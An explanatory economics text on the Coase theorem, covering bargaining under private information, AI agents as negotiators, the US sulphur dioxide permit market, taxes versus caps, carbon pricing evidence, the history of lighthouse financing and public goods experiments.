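Bees cross property lines, so a grower could skimp on hives and rely on the neighbours' bees. According to Econlib's account of the growers Cheung studied, each orchard owner by custom used about as many hives per acre as the owners nearby, and anyone who didn't became known as a bad neighbour. Cheung refuted Meade's example, but it was an easy one for a market because a beekeeper can count hives, load them on to a lorry and withhold them from a grower who doesn't pay. Nobody can do that with wild bees or clean air.

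Pollution is a harder test, but Deryugina and colleagues found some actual bargains over it. The French mineral-water company Vittel signed long-term contracts with 26 farmers to cut the fertiliser that was putting nitrates into its spring. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about ash from its power station and the town's lawyers threatened to sue. France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands agreed in 1972 to share the cost of keeping a French potash mine's salt out of the Rhine, though at one point the Dutch recalled their ambassador.

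Each of these cases had at least one large, well-funded party with a lot to gain and few enough others to bargain with. Deals that never happened leave little trace, so a list of successes doesn't show how often bargaining succeeds. Deryugina and colleagues also found many cases that looked suitable for bargaining but went to court, often because the two sides disagreed about who held the right to begin with.

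### What each side keeps to itself

In Hoffman and Spitzer's most successful setting, the players could see each other's payoffs, but real neighbours generally cannot. The rancher knows what the third steer earns, the farmer can only guess, and each has a reason to mislead the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that such private information can by itself prevent the efficient bargain the Coase theorem predicts, even if talking, writing contracts and enforcing them cost nothing.

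Suppose the rancher holds the right to graze a strip of land that the farmer wants to plant. The strip is worth between $0 and $100 to each of them, with every value equally likely, and each knows only their own value. Efficiency requires a sale whenever the farmer's value is higher.

One way to bargain is for both to name a price at the same time. If the farmer's bid is at least as high as the rancher's price, they trade halfway between the two. A rancher who asks for more than the strip is worth to them gets a higher price if the sale goes through, but is more likely to lose the sale. When both sides balance these effects, the rancher asks for $25 plus two thirds of the strip's value to the rancher, and the farmer bids $8.33 plus two thirds of its value to the farmer. A rancher who values the strip at $30 asks for $45. A farmer who values it at $60 bids $48.33, and they trade at $46.67.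 A farmer who values it at $50 bids only $41.67, so they don't trade, even though the farmer values the strip at $20 more than the rancher does.

Under these strategies, the strip changes hands only if the farmer values it at least $25 more than the rancher does (1/4 on the original scale from 0 to 1). Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure would do better on average, whether it used offers and counter-offers, sealed envelopes or a mediator, if either side can refuse to trade and no outsider adds money.

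| Average over all possible pairs | Everyone's values known | Best possible bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | 50% | 28% |
| Gain | $16.67 | $14.06 |

The best bargain captures 84% of the possible gain, as Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) also report in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. It misses nearly half of the worthwhile sales, but only the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

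Every worthwhile sale would happen if the farmer paid what the strip is worth to the rancher and the rancher received what it is worth to the farmer. Neither could gain by lying, because what each person says doesn't affect their own price. But if the strip is worth $30 to the rancher and $60 to the farmer, the farmer pays $30, the rancher receives $60, and someone else must provide the other $30. The average shortfall is $16.67, as large as the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller average subsidy would produce every worthwhile sale.

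The theorem doesn't apply if both sides know that the farmer values the strip more. For example, if the rancher's value is certainly below $40 and the farmer's certainly above $60, a fixed price of $50 always works. Competition also reduces the loss. Ausubel and colleagues report that with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of the number on each side, so doubling the traders cuts it to about a quarter. This helps explain why Smith's students traded so efficiently with cards that nobody else could see, but a farmer with one neighbour doesn't have that competition. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, finds that private information tends to destroy the largest share of the gains when the gains are small.

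Laboratory evidence favours Myerson and Satterthwaite over the simple Coase theorem. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An experimental study of the effect of private information in the Coase theorem*, compared two-person bargaining under full and private information. With private information, the players reached efficient outcomes significantly less often, and many negotiations broke down. Their results were also biased towards whatever would have happened without an agreement, so the initial right still affected the outcome even though the two sides could bargain easily.

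### Comparing real markets with real governments

Coase warned against comparing an actual market with an ideal government when private bargains fail. He described the state as "a fallible administration subject to political pressures", and pointed out that a general regulation will also apply in some places where it makes no sense. He listed several ways to deal with a harm. The parties could bargain, one firm could buy all the affected land and manage it as a whole, the state could regulate, or everybody could put up with the harm because each remedy cost more than it saved. Coase suspected that economists overrated regulation, but he said that deciding how far to limit it would take detailed study of how each arrangement worked in practice.

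Harold Demsetz, replying in 1969 to Arrow's work on the economics of invention, used the term "nirvana approach" for the mistake of comparing an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one and treating any gap as proof of inefficiency. Cheung made a similar complaint, reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the day 2194* (2017), that a writer can justify any government action on grounds of efficiency by assuming that markets are costly and governments cheap. The criticism also applies to opponents of regulation, who can always assume that the neighbours would have come to an arrangement.

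Private information makes the comparison harder, because officials don't know the neighbours' values either. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, examined what this means for the case for private bargaining. In the grazing example, either bargaining or an official's order can do better, depending on the range of possible values. If both values lie between $0 and $100, an official who orders the strip handed to the farmer achieves nothing on average, because the rancher is as likely as the farmer to value it more. The best voluntary bargain gains $14.06 on average. If the farmer's value instead lies between $50 and $150, the average gain with full information would be about $52. The best voluntary bargain gains about $47, while the official's order gains $50, even though it sometimes takes the strip from a rancher who values it more.

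The official would do at least as well by giving the farmer the right at the start and letting the rancher buy it back. Coase recommended something close to this for cases where deals are expensive. He thought judges should consider the economic consequences when they decide who holds a right. This also suggests a starting point for safety. If strangers nearly always value protection from a danger more than a firm values being free to cause it, giving them the right to that protection means they don't have to bargain for it, which they are badly placed to do.

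Governments have an advantage over private bargainers because they can make people take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite noted that earlier economists had designed schemes that reach efficient outcomes without outside money, but in which some people expect to lose and would refuse to join if they could. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments meant to achieve efficiency without anyone disclosing private information. Each participant's payment depends on how far their action departs from the market average and on a price tied to outcomes that everyone can observe.

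### AI agents as bargainers

Most of the costs on Coase's list come from searching, talking, writing and checking, all of which software might do cheaply. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents (programs that search, negotiate and pay on someone's behalf) to cut the cost of using markets dramatically. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, extends the idea to pollution and planning disputes. Krier leads a policy team at the AI company Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

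In one of Krier's examples, a parent of a child with asthma has an agent that charges diesel lorries a "clean air fee" to enter the street. A delivery lorry's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route and either pays or goes round. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their price. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a group and name a single price for a factory's emissions. If this worked, it would remove much of the cost that stopped the 1,000 households from buying their filter.

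Krier recognises that one resident could hold out for an absurd sum, and suggests that homeowners facing a developer form a bargaining club. Each owner privately states the least they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that owners would not gain by exaggerating, because they all receive the same price. But a common price can block a worthwhile project. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $10,000 and $40,000, and the project is worth $80,000 to the developer. The project should go ahead, since the owners need only $60,000 in total. But a common price would have to be $40,000 to satisfy all three, so the developer would have to pay $120,000 and the deal would fail. If the club instead paid each owner the figure they stated, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

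Faster software does not remove this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers every bargaining procedure that people can refuse to join, including one that two programs complete in a millisecond. A software agent loyal to the rancher who values the strip at $30 would still ask for $45, because asking for less would cost the rancher money. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information to get better prices, and they do not assume that the resulting markets will be efficient. They also describe a new kind of congestion, in which agents can write job applications for almost nothing and employers may receive so many that finding the right candidate becomes harder.

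Agents could still reduce the loss by bringing in more buyers and sellers, since competition weakens the incentive to exaggerate. That would help more with lorry routes, where a driver can choose among many streets, than with a dispute between two neighbours. It would do little for people who don't know what they are being asked to accept. An agent could ask every household near a chemical plant how much it would want to be paid to bear a small risk of an explosion, but the plant's owners know far more about the size of that risk than the households do.

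Someone also has to decide who holds the rights before the agents start bargaining. Krier calls this a collective choice, and suggests starting from existing law and changing it through democratic politics. Courts would still have to enforce the contracts. The Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, announced a live trial of some of these ideas in *Coasean bargaining in the real world*. At a temporary village in California in June 2026, each person staying more than a day was to have an agent that could propose dinners, negotiate community decisions and take part in governance. The stakes are lower than with a factory's emissions, but that suits a first test of whether people trust an agent to bargain for them.

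Krier doesn't extend the proposal to catastrophic risks. Someone who means to release a pathogen has no interest in bargaining, and Krier argues that no price can cover a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation. He would leave such dangers to the state, which would forbid the acts.

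## Coal-fired power stations and the market in sulphur dioxide permits

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which can drift for hundreds of miles and turns into acid rain and fine particles that people breathe in. Neither the power company nor its customers pay for this harm, so it is an externality like the smoke in the $60 market. But it harms millions of people, and few of them could name the power station responsible. In 1990 the United States Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the first large-scale use of a market to try to correct an environmental externality.

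### The damage from coal power

*Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) estimated the damage each American industry's air pollution did in 2002 and compared it with the industry's value added. Value added is the market value of an industry's output minus the cost of the inputs it bought from other firms.

Muller and colleagues' computer model covered six pollutants from 10,000 sources. It estimated where the wind would carry each pollutant, how many people, crops and buildings it would reach, how many more people would fall ill or die, and the total damage in dollars. They first ran the model with actual emissions, then added one ton of one pollutant at one source and ran it again. The rise in national damage was the harm done by that extra ton. They did this for every pollutant at every source, 60,000 times in all, then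 multiplied each result by the tons of that pollutant the source emitted.

Coal-fired power stations did $53.4 billion of damage, more than a quarter of the total for all industries and 2.2 times their value added. Sulphur dioxide caused 87% of the damage, and early deaths made up 94% of the damage. The damage came to 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 cents with the estimated harm from carbon dioxide included. Households in states that relied mainly on coal were then paying about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

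These figures depend heavily on the value placed on a human life. Muller and colleagues used $6 million for an average worker and less for older people, who have fewer years to lose. With $2 million instead, the estimated damage fell to 0.8 times value added. With $6 million for every age, it rose to 5.6 times, because most people killed by air pollution are elderly. The ranking of industries barely changed, so we can be much more certain that coal power did the most damage than that the damage was twice its value added.

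Even the higher figures don't mean that the country should have closed its coal plants. Value added doesn't include how much more than the price buyers would have paid for electricity, and the plants could have cut much of their pollution without shutting down. Muller and colleagues estimated that an efficient limit on sulphur dioxide would have reduced the damage by about $30 billion while raising the cost of pollution control only slightly.

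### Distant victims and a village that could bargain

A loss of $53.4 billion a year is about $185 for each of the 288 million people then living in the United States. Coase's farmer would have offered the rancher money to stop such a loss, but here transaction costs were far too high. The power companies had also made bargaining harder. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how utilities built more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high, to meet the limits on local pollution that the government set in the 1970s. The chimneys spared the neighbours, who might have struck a deal with a company, and sent the gas to strangers tens or hundreds of miles downwind. Most of those strangers could not have known they had anything to bargain over, because the evidence that fine particles kill people mounted only in the decade after 1990.

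The residents of Cheshire, Ohio, were much better placed. They lived beside the General James M. Gavin power station, where new pollution-control equipment began to produce a blue haze of sulphuric acid in 2001. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pollution Fears Power the Sale of Ohio Hamlet to Energy Company*, people complained of burning eyes and sores on their lips. The village had 221 residents, everyone could see where the haze came from, and many hired the same lawyers, who approached the plant's owner, American Electric Power.

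In April 2002 the company agreed to pay $20 million for about 200 parcels of land. AEP (2002) said the land would give the plant room to unload more coal barges and that the purchase also addressed the neighbours' concerns. ABC News reported that residents promised in return not to file health claims. The company denied that its emissions were harmful, and in the Herald-Standard's *Power company offers cash for homes and promise not to sue*, its spokesman called the purchase "a real estate deal." Deryugina and colleagues counted all 90 houses as sold, but about a dozen owners refused to sell.

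In Coase's terms this may have been a good bargain, since moving a village can cost less than shutting down a power station. But it covered only the people who took part. Some residents just outside the village were angry that the company had left them out, and people across the river in West Virginia who may have seen the same cloud got no buyout either. The West Virginia Record's *Settlement entered in AEP's sulfur case* reports that a federal lawsuit, which the cloud helped to provoke, later led to limits on the plant's acid emissions. The sale did nothing for the distant victims of the plant's sulphur dioxide, who did not know the plant's name.

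### How a permit market moves the cuts to the cheapest plants

Before 1990, American pollution rules usually told each plant how much it could emit or which equipment to install. The Clean Air Act Amendments of that year limited power stations' total sulphur dioxide emissions instead. The first phase, from 1995, covered the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000, some 3,200 units together could emit no more than 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. The government gave the power companies permits, each good for one ton, mostly in proportion to their past emissions. A company could use its permits, sell them or save them for a later year.

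Suppose two plants emit 100 tons each, and the government wants a total of 120 tons. Plant A can switch to low-sulphur coal, so its first ton costs $5 to cut, and each further ton costs $5 more than the one before. Plant B is far from the low-sulphur mines, so its costs start at $15 and rise by $15 a ton. If each must cut 40 tons, the last ton costs A $200 and B $600. If instead each plant receives 60 one-ton permits and can trade them, B will buy permits to avoid its most expensive cuts, and A will make extra cuts and sell the permits it no longer needs. They stop trading when the last ton cut costs each of them $300.

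| | Equal cuts, no trading | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A cuts | 40 tons for $4,000 | 60 tons for $9,000 |
| Plant B cuts | 40 tons for $12,000 | 20 tons for $3,000 |
| Payment for 20 permits | none | B pays A $6,000 |
| Cost to A after payment | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost to B after payment | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Total cost | $16,000 | $12,000 |

The air is equally clean with or without trading, but trading saves both plants money. If the government gave all 120 permits to B, A would have to buy 40, but the plants would still make the same cuts. This is an example of the Coase theorem, and it let Congress hand out permits in whatever way won the most votes without making the programme more expensive. The regulator only needs to decide the total emissions it wants, and doesn't need to know either plant's costs. Plott's tradable licences worked in the same way.

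### Results against forecast

Power stations cut their sulphur dioxide emissions from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though they generated 25% more electricity from coal. They met the long-term goal in 2007, and by 2010 emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons. The government monitored chimneys continuously and charged $2,000 for each ton emitted without a permit, so almost every plant complied.

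The programme cost much less than the government had forecast. Schmalensee and Stavins report savings of between 15% and 90% compared with more prescriptive rules, depending on the rules used for comparison. Some of the savings came from cheaper rail freight rather than from the permits. Congress had freed railways to set their own prices in 1976 and 1980, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest then fell by more than half. Emissions from the plants in the programme were already falling before it began, and cheaper rail freight accounts for about a third of the cuts in its early years. In the first two years, the cost of cutting another ton still varied a good deal between plants, so trading missed some possible savings.

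Schmalensee and Stavins estimate that the permit programme had annual benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion and annual costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from better human health. Congress had wanted to protect lakes and forests from acid rain, but the ecological gains were small and probably worth less than the programme cost.

### How the market collapsed

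Congress set the cap just short of the point where it expected further cuts to become much more expensive, partly so that the president could keep a campaign promise. It did not base the cap on an estimate of the harm. When evidence of the deaths emerged, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no power to lower the cap. Muller and colleagues found that at most plants the damage from an extra ton of sulphur dioxide still exceeded the price of a permit, which means the cap was too loose.

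President George W. Bush asked Congress for a tighter cap in 2002, but the bill died in committee in 2005. The EPA then tried to achieve the same result through its Clean Air Interstate Rule, which required plants in many eastern states to hand in three permits for each ton instead of one. Saved permits would count under the new rule, so companies rushed to buy them. The price rose from $273 in the 2004 auction to $703 in 2005. Hurricanes and railway breakdowns that delayed low-sulphur coal helped push it above $1,200 in the open market later that year.

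North Carolina and others sued, arguing that the law obliged each state to stop its pollution from spoiling a neighbour's air, and that under the rule a plant could ignore this duty by buying permits from far away. In July 2008 a federal appeals court agreed and struck down the rule. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 that day. The court later let the rule stand until the EPA could replace it. The replacement, completed in 2011, gave each state its own limit and allowed little trading between states. Once these limits were stricter than the national cap, hardly anyone needed a national permit.

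The states' argument made some economic sense. A ton of sulphur dioxide released upwind of a large city kills more people than a ton released over empty country, but a plant needed one permit for either. Requiring plants to use more permits where their emissions did more harm might have been an improvement, though the programme didn't create the serious local concentrations of pollution that critics had feared.

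The EPA still auctions 2.8% of the permits every year, as the 1990 law requires, and says it cannot set a minimum price (EPA, 2026). Permits for immediate use sold for $0.56 a ton in 2012. In 2023, some sold for as little as $0.04 a ton (EPA, *2023 SO2 Allowance Auction*, 2023). In March 2026, the agency offered 250,000 permits and received no bids (EPA, *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction*, 2026).

Air quality held up when the permit market collapsed. EPA (2024) reports that annual sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell by 96% between 1990 and 2023, helped by the later rules and a shift from coal to natural gas. But Reilly (2026) reports in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* that emissions from coal plants rose by 18% in 2025, to 705,000 tons. The original cap could not prevent this rise because it is more than 12 times as high as those emissions.

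This history supports Coase's warning that administrations are fallible, but comparing the programme with a perfect one would be what Demsetz called the nirvana approach. The realistic alternatives were more expensive rules or no limit at all, and private bargaining had produced a buyout of one village. Over a longer period, *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* estimates that air-pollution damage fell from roughly 30% of American output after the Second World War to under 10% in 2016. Most of the rules in force over those decades were ordinary regulations without trading.

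### Choosing between a tax and a cap

Congress could have taxed sulphur dioxide instead of capping it. If a regulator knows what it costs firms to cut pollution, a tax and a cap can produce the same result, so the choice matters only when the regulator is unsure of those costs. As Pizer explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, a tax then fixes the cost of the last ton cut but leaves the number of tons uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which kind of uncertainty does less damage.

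Suppose the regulator expects the qth ton to cost $2q to cut, but the true cost of every ton will be either $20 higher or $20 lower, with equal probability, and only the firms will know which. Each ton does $60 of harm, however many are emitted. With a $60 tax, firms cut 20 tons if costs are high and 40 if they are low, which is the right amount in each case. Now suppose a cap requires a cut of 30 tons instead. If costs are high, the last ten tons cost more to cut than the harm they would have done. If costs are low, firms stop ten tons too soon. Either way the waste is ½ × 10 × 20 = $100.

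Now suppose that harm rises steeply with emissions, so that cutting the 20th ton prevents $120 of harm, the 30th $60 and the 40th nothing. The right cut is then 27.5 tons if costs are high and 32.5 tons if they are low. The cap is close to right in both cases, but the tax still leads firms to cut 20 tons in the first case and 40 in the second.

| | Waste with a $60 tax | Waste with a cap |
|---|---|---|
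| Every ton does the same harm | $0 | $100 |
| Harm rises steeply with emissions | $225 | $25 |

Weitzman's rule compares c, the rate at which the cost of cutting another ton rises as firms cut more, with b, the rate at which the harm prevented by another ton falls. A tax does better than a cap if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller. If b and c are constant, the tax's average advantage is σ²(c − b)/2c², where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs. Here σ² is 400 and c is 2, so the advantage is $100 when b is 0 and −$200 when b is 6. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the choice unless it is linked to uncertainty about costs, because firms respond only to their costs and to the tax or cap.

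If deaths rise roughly in proportion to sulphur dioxide, the rule favours a tax, which would also have spared companies the swings in the permit price. The rule also favours a tax on carbon dioxide, which builds up over so many years that one year's emissions hardly change the harm done by another ton. The case for a tax is weaker if firms can save permits from cheap years for expensive ones, because this smooths out much of the cost uncertainty. Permits also had a political advantage, since Congress could win over power companies by giving them permits for free, whereas a tax would have charged them. A limit is clearly better than a tax when harm rises very abruptly. For example, a bridge that will collapse under 40 tons needs a weight limit rather than a toll that rises with weight.

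### What carbon prices have achieved

Governments have since applied both taxes and permits to greenhouse gases. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and permit schemes, which cover just over 29% of the world's emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a ton. As with sulphur dioxide, a later government can abolish these schemes. Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025, and H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* gives this as the main reason that worldwide revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% that year.

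The largest review of the results, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024), combined 80 studies of 21 schemes and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions. On average, emissions were 10.4% lower than they would have been without the scheme, or 6.8% lower after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

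Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, re-analysed the same evidence and reached a more cautious conclusion. The 2024 review had left out studies with weak designs and studies too small to detect a realistic effect, but in separate tests. Piseddu and colleagues left out both at once and judged what was realistic separately for each scheme. Only nine schemes still showed clear cuts. Eight were regional trials in China, which both papers pooled into a single estimate. The other covered power stations in the north-eastern United States, where the permit price averaged $3 and cheap shale gas was replacing coal.

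The median price in these studies was only $12 a ton. At that price, plant A in the two-plant example would cut about two tons out of 100 and plant B less than one. A mild winter or a drop in gas prices could easily hide changes that small. Piseddu and colleagues therefore warn that their results don't show that carbon pricing fails, because the same noise makes that claim just as hard to support.

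## Lighthouses and the free-rider problem

The rules on sulphur dioxide cleaned the air for millions of people, and no company could have sold that cleaner air to some of them while withholding it from the rest. Clean air is a public good, so everyone who breathes it has a reason to free ride, leaving others to pay for it.

The lighthouse is the traditional example of a public good. A beam that guides one ship past the rocks will guide a second at no extra cost, and the keeper can't hide it from a captain who refuses to pay. *The Lighthouse in Economics* (Coase, 1974) traces the example through a century of economics. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build lighthouses for profit without a compulsory levy, because ships at sea could not be made to pay a toll. Henry Sidgwick and Pigou repeated the point more cautiously, and Paul Samuelson included it in his widely used economics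 textbook.

### What four shipowners would pay for

Samuelson's 1954 paper on public spending set out how much of a public good is efficient, a theory he traced back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. With an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer eats a different loaf, so a loaf is worth baking if one person values it at more than it costs. Everyone uses the same unit of a public good, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. The efficient quantity is where the total value of one more unit equals its cost. Bergstrom's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (1993) calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, and notes that it assumes taxes do no economic damage themselves.

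Suppose four shipowners use the same stretch of coast, and a light there costs £10 a year for each hour it burns each night. If it already burns for g hours, each owner values another hour at £(12 − g) a year. An owner acting alone pays for more light until 12 − g = 10, which is at two hours. The other three then value another hour at £10 or less, so they add nothing. But a third hour would be worth £9.50 to each of the four owners, or £38 in all. The efficient amount is 9.5 hours, where the owners' combined value of another hour, 4 × (12 − g), equals its £10 cost. Together, the owners gain £68 a year after costs with two hours of light, and would gain £180.50 with 9.5 hours.

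They could sign a contract to share the bill equally, but each would do better by staying out while the others signed. The table assumes that the signers buy the amount of light that is best for them as a group.

| Owners who sign | Hours of light | Gain to each signer | Gain to each free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | £2.00 | £22.00 |
| 2 | 7 | £24.50 | £59.50 |
| 3 | 8.7 | £37.56 | £66.44 |
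| 4 | 9.5 | £45.13 | none left |

If one owner has signed, a second gains by joining, because he gets £24.50 instead of £22. A third would get £37.56 by joining and £59.50 by staying out, so the contract stops at two owners. The gap between the efficient amount and what an owner would buy alone widens as the number of owners grows. With 100 owners, the efficient amount is 11.9 hours, but an owner acting alone would still buy two hours.

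A government could tax each owner £2.50 for each hour, and all four would then vote for 9.5 hours. But the government can't easily find out what the light is worth to each of them. Suppose it charges each owner an hourly rate equal to the value that owner reports for the last hour. If one of them understates every hour's value by £3, the light burns for 8.75 hours, and that owner pays £2.19 a year instead of £23.75. Samuelson thought this incentive to lie was the main reason that no market price could guide the supply of a public good.

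Samuelson argued that lighthouses shouldn't charge tolls even if they could collect them from every ship. Serving one more ship costs the lighthouse nothing, so a toll that keeps any ship away is wasteful. Coase found it odd to argue both that governments had to run lighthouses because firms couldn't charge, and that firms shouldn't charge even if they could. He also thought the waste was tiny. British light dues in the early 1970s came to less than 1% of the cost of running the ships that paid them, and a ship owed nothing more after six or ten voyages in a year.

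### Private lighthouses and the king's tolls

Coase complained that no economist who used the example had studied how anyone paid for lighthouses. In England and Wales the main authority was Trinity House, a seamen's guild with a royal charter. It built no lighthouses between 1610 and 1675, while private individuals built at least ten. A promoter would collect signatures from shipowners who said they wanted a light and would pay for it, then ask the Crown for a patent, the right to build the lighthouse and charge a toll. Agents in the ports, often customs officers, worked out which lights a ship had passed and charged a fraction of a penny per ton for each.

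The promoters took risks. Henry Winstanley spent £8,000 on a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks, 14 miles off Plymouth, and had taken in £4,000 when the great storm of 1703 destroyed the tower and killed him. Others rebuilt it for the profits. By 1820 there were 46 lighthouses, of which private individuals had built 34 and still ran 22. In 1836 Parliament decided to transfer the remaining private lighthouses to Trinity House, which paid £445,000 for the light on the Skerries alone. Coase concluded that private enterprise could provide a lighthouse service, and that the government's role had been "limited to the establishment and enforcement of property rights in the lighthouse."

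Critics disputed that last claim. Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, found that the government did substantially more for lighthouse owners than for other businesses. It fixed the charges, which also assured captains that nobody would demand extra from a ship in trouble, and it punished people who didn't pay. Bertrand (2006), in *The Coasean Analysis of Lighthouse Financing*, challenged Coase's picture of a relatively efficient, privately financed system and pointed out that the Crown could fine or imprison shipowners over unpaid dues. Hansen (2015) replied that Coase himself described the government's involvement and never claimed it was small.

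Much of this dispute is over words, but the kind of right a lighthouse owner held does matter. A baker's property right in a loaf lets the baker refuse to hand it over, whereas a lighthouse patent let its owner charge a captain who had not asked for the light and could not decline it. That is much closer to a tax, and Mill had allowed for it when he mentioned a compulsory levy.

### Lights without a compulsory toll

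Lights that had no power to make ships pay are a better test. National Transport Trust's *Lizard Lighthouse* describes how a promoter called Killigrew finished a tower on the Lizard, in Cornwall, in 1619 and relied on voluntary payments. The light was a great benefit to sailors, but the shipowners gave nothing. According to Lindberg (2013), in *From Private to Public Provision of Public Goods*, Killigrew testified that many Dutch merchants approved of it. King James I then imposed a toll of a halfpenny a ton, but the shipowners objected furiously, the king withdrew the patent, and the tower was demolished.

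Sir John Clayton later obtained a patent for lights at five sites and boasted that 500 shipowners and merchants had promised to contribute, so the Crown saw no need to make anyone pay. According to The World Lighthouse Hub, only the lights at Corton were ever lit, and sea charts marked the other towers as lighthouses "that hath no lights".

The best evidence on the other side is a lightship described by Candela and Geloso (2018) in *The lightship in economics*. In 1731 Robert Hamblin, a barber turned shipmaster, and David Avery, a promoter of business schemes who was short of money, moored a vessel with two lanterns at the Nore, a sandbank in the Thames estuary. Their patent covered only the invention and gave them no right to collect dues. They left subscription sheets in London's coffee houses and taverns, where shipowners could promise to pay between sixpence and one shilling and sixpence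 a voyage. Trinity House complained that they were infringing its privileges, and the Crown cancelled the patent in 1732. Avery kept the light going, then leased the right to run it from Trinity House for £100 a year.

Subscribing in advance deals with part of the free-rider problem, because a promoter can refuse to build the light unless enough people sign. Merchants who met daily in coffee houses could also put pressure on those who did not pay. Candela and Geloso estimate that the lightship cost at most £345 a year to run and could have earned £675 if everyone had paid, so it would have made a profit if about half the ships had paid. No record of the actual receipts supports this, and the voluntary period lasted only two years. Candela and Geloso do establish that Trinity House used its legal privileges to stop a cheaper competitor, and that the competitor had planned further lightships.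 No one knows whether voluntary payment would have lasted at the Nore, let alone on an empty coast.

Charges for a service that ships cannot avoid can also pay for a light. In *Why Consider the Lighthouse a Public Good?*, Candela and Geloso argue that lighthouse owners could have bundled lights with pilotage or docking, which a port can withhold from ships that don't pay. English harbour authorities did this by charging ships that used the port and spending the money on piers, docks and lights near the entrance.

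### What private owners charged, and what they didn't build

Bogart, Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Organizations and efficiency in public services*, used an 1834 parliamentary inquiry to compare lighthouses owned privately, by Trinity House and by harbour authorities. Private owners charged an average of 0.67 pence a ton, and Trinity House charged 0.39. Private owners had about 77% of their revenue left after running costs, compared with 45% for Trinity House. The price difference remained after the researchers allowed for each light's location and age. Harbour authorities spent the least on upkeep per mile of visibility.

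The high margins in 1832 were partly a reward for risks that people like Winstanley took long before, so they don't prove that private owners had overcharged from the start. But a ship that had to pass a light had to pay its dues, however high the margin. The power to compel payment solved the free-rider problem but also created a monopoly. Nationalisation didn't immediately lower dues, which barely changed between 1834 and 1844 because Trinity House had borrowed heavily to buy the private lights and needed the dues to repay the loans.

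Technology also changed the problem. Conversable Economist's *An Update Concerning the Economics of Lighthouses* (2020) summarises Theresa Levitt's argument that Coase and Mill were describing different things. Early lights burned candles or coal, could be seen from about five miles away at most, and mainly marked harbours, where an agent could charge each arriving ship. Mirrors in the 1780s and Augustin Fresnel's lenses in the 1820s made lamps far brighter, so a chain of lights could cover a whole coast, including empty stretches that ships passed without stopping. France, which had abolished private lighthouses in 1792, paid for Fresnel's work and installed the lenses around its coast. No private owner in England invested in them. *The Swedish lighthouse system 1650–1890* (Lindberg, 2015) found that private lights were marginal in Sweden and that merchants were willing to pay taxes for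 public ones.

Coase was right that private people could finance, build and run lighthouses, which Samuelson's textbook had denied, but nearly all of these businesses depended on a toll that the state made compulsory, as his critics pointed out. A government may not need to produce public goods itself, including those that keep people safe, but someone usually has to make the beneficiaries pay.

### Contribution experiments

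Killigrew collected nothing, but Avery and Hamblin found people who would subscribe. Economists have studied voluntary giving under more controlled conditions, with a game in which four players each get 20 tokens. Players can keep their tokens or put them into a common pot, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. Contributing a token earns the group 1.6 tokens but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends up with 44.

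In a public goods game, a player who cares only about money should give nothing. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of the early experiments found that people typically first gave 40% to 60% of their tokens. When they played again, contributions fell round by round, often to a small fraction by the end, which is much closer to what the theory of free riding predicts.

One explanation is that players start out confused and gradually learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. James Andreoni tested this in 1988 by unexpectedly restarting the game after the last round. Contributions jumped back up, which would not have happened if players had only been learning to free ride. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr later asked players how much they would give for each amount that the others might give. About half would give more if others did, though usually a little less than the others,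 and about 30% would give nothing whatever the others did. In a group with both types, contributions will fall as the conditional givers cut back in response to the free riders and then to each other.

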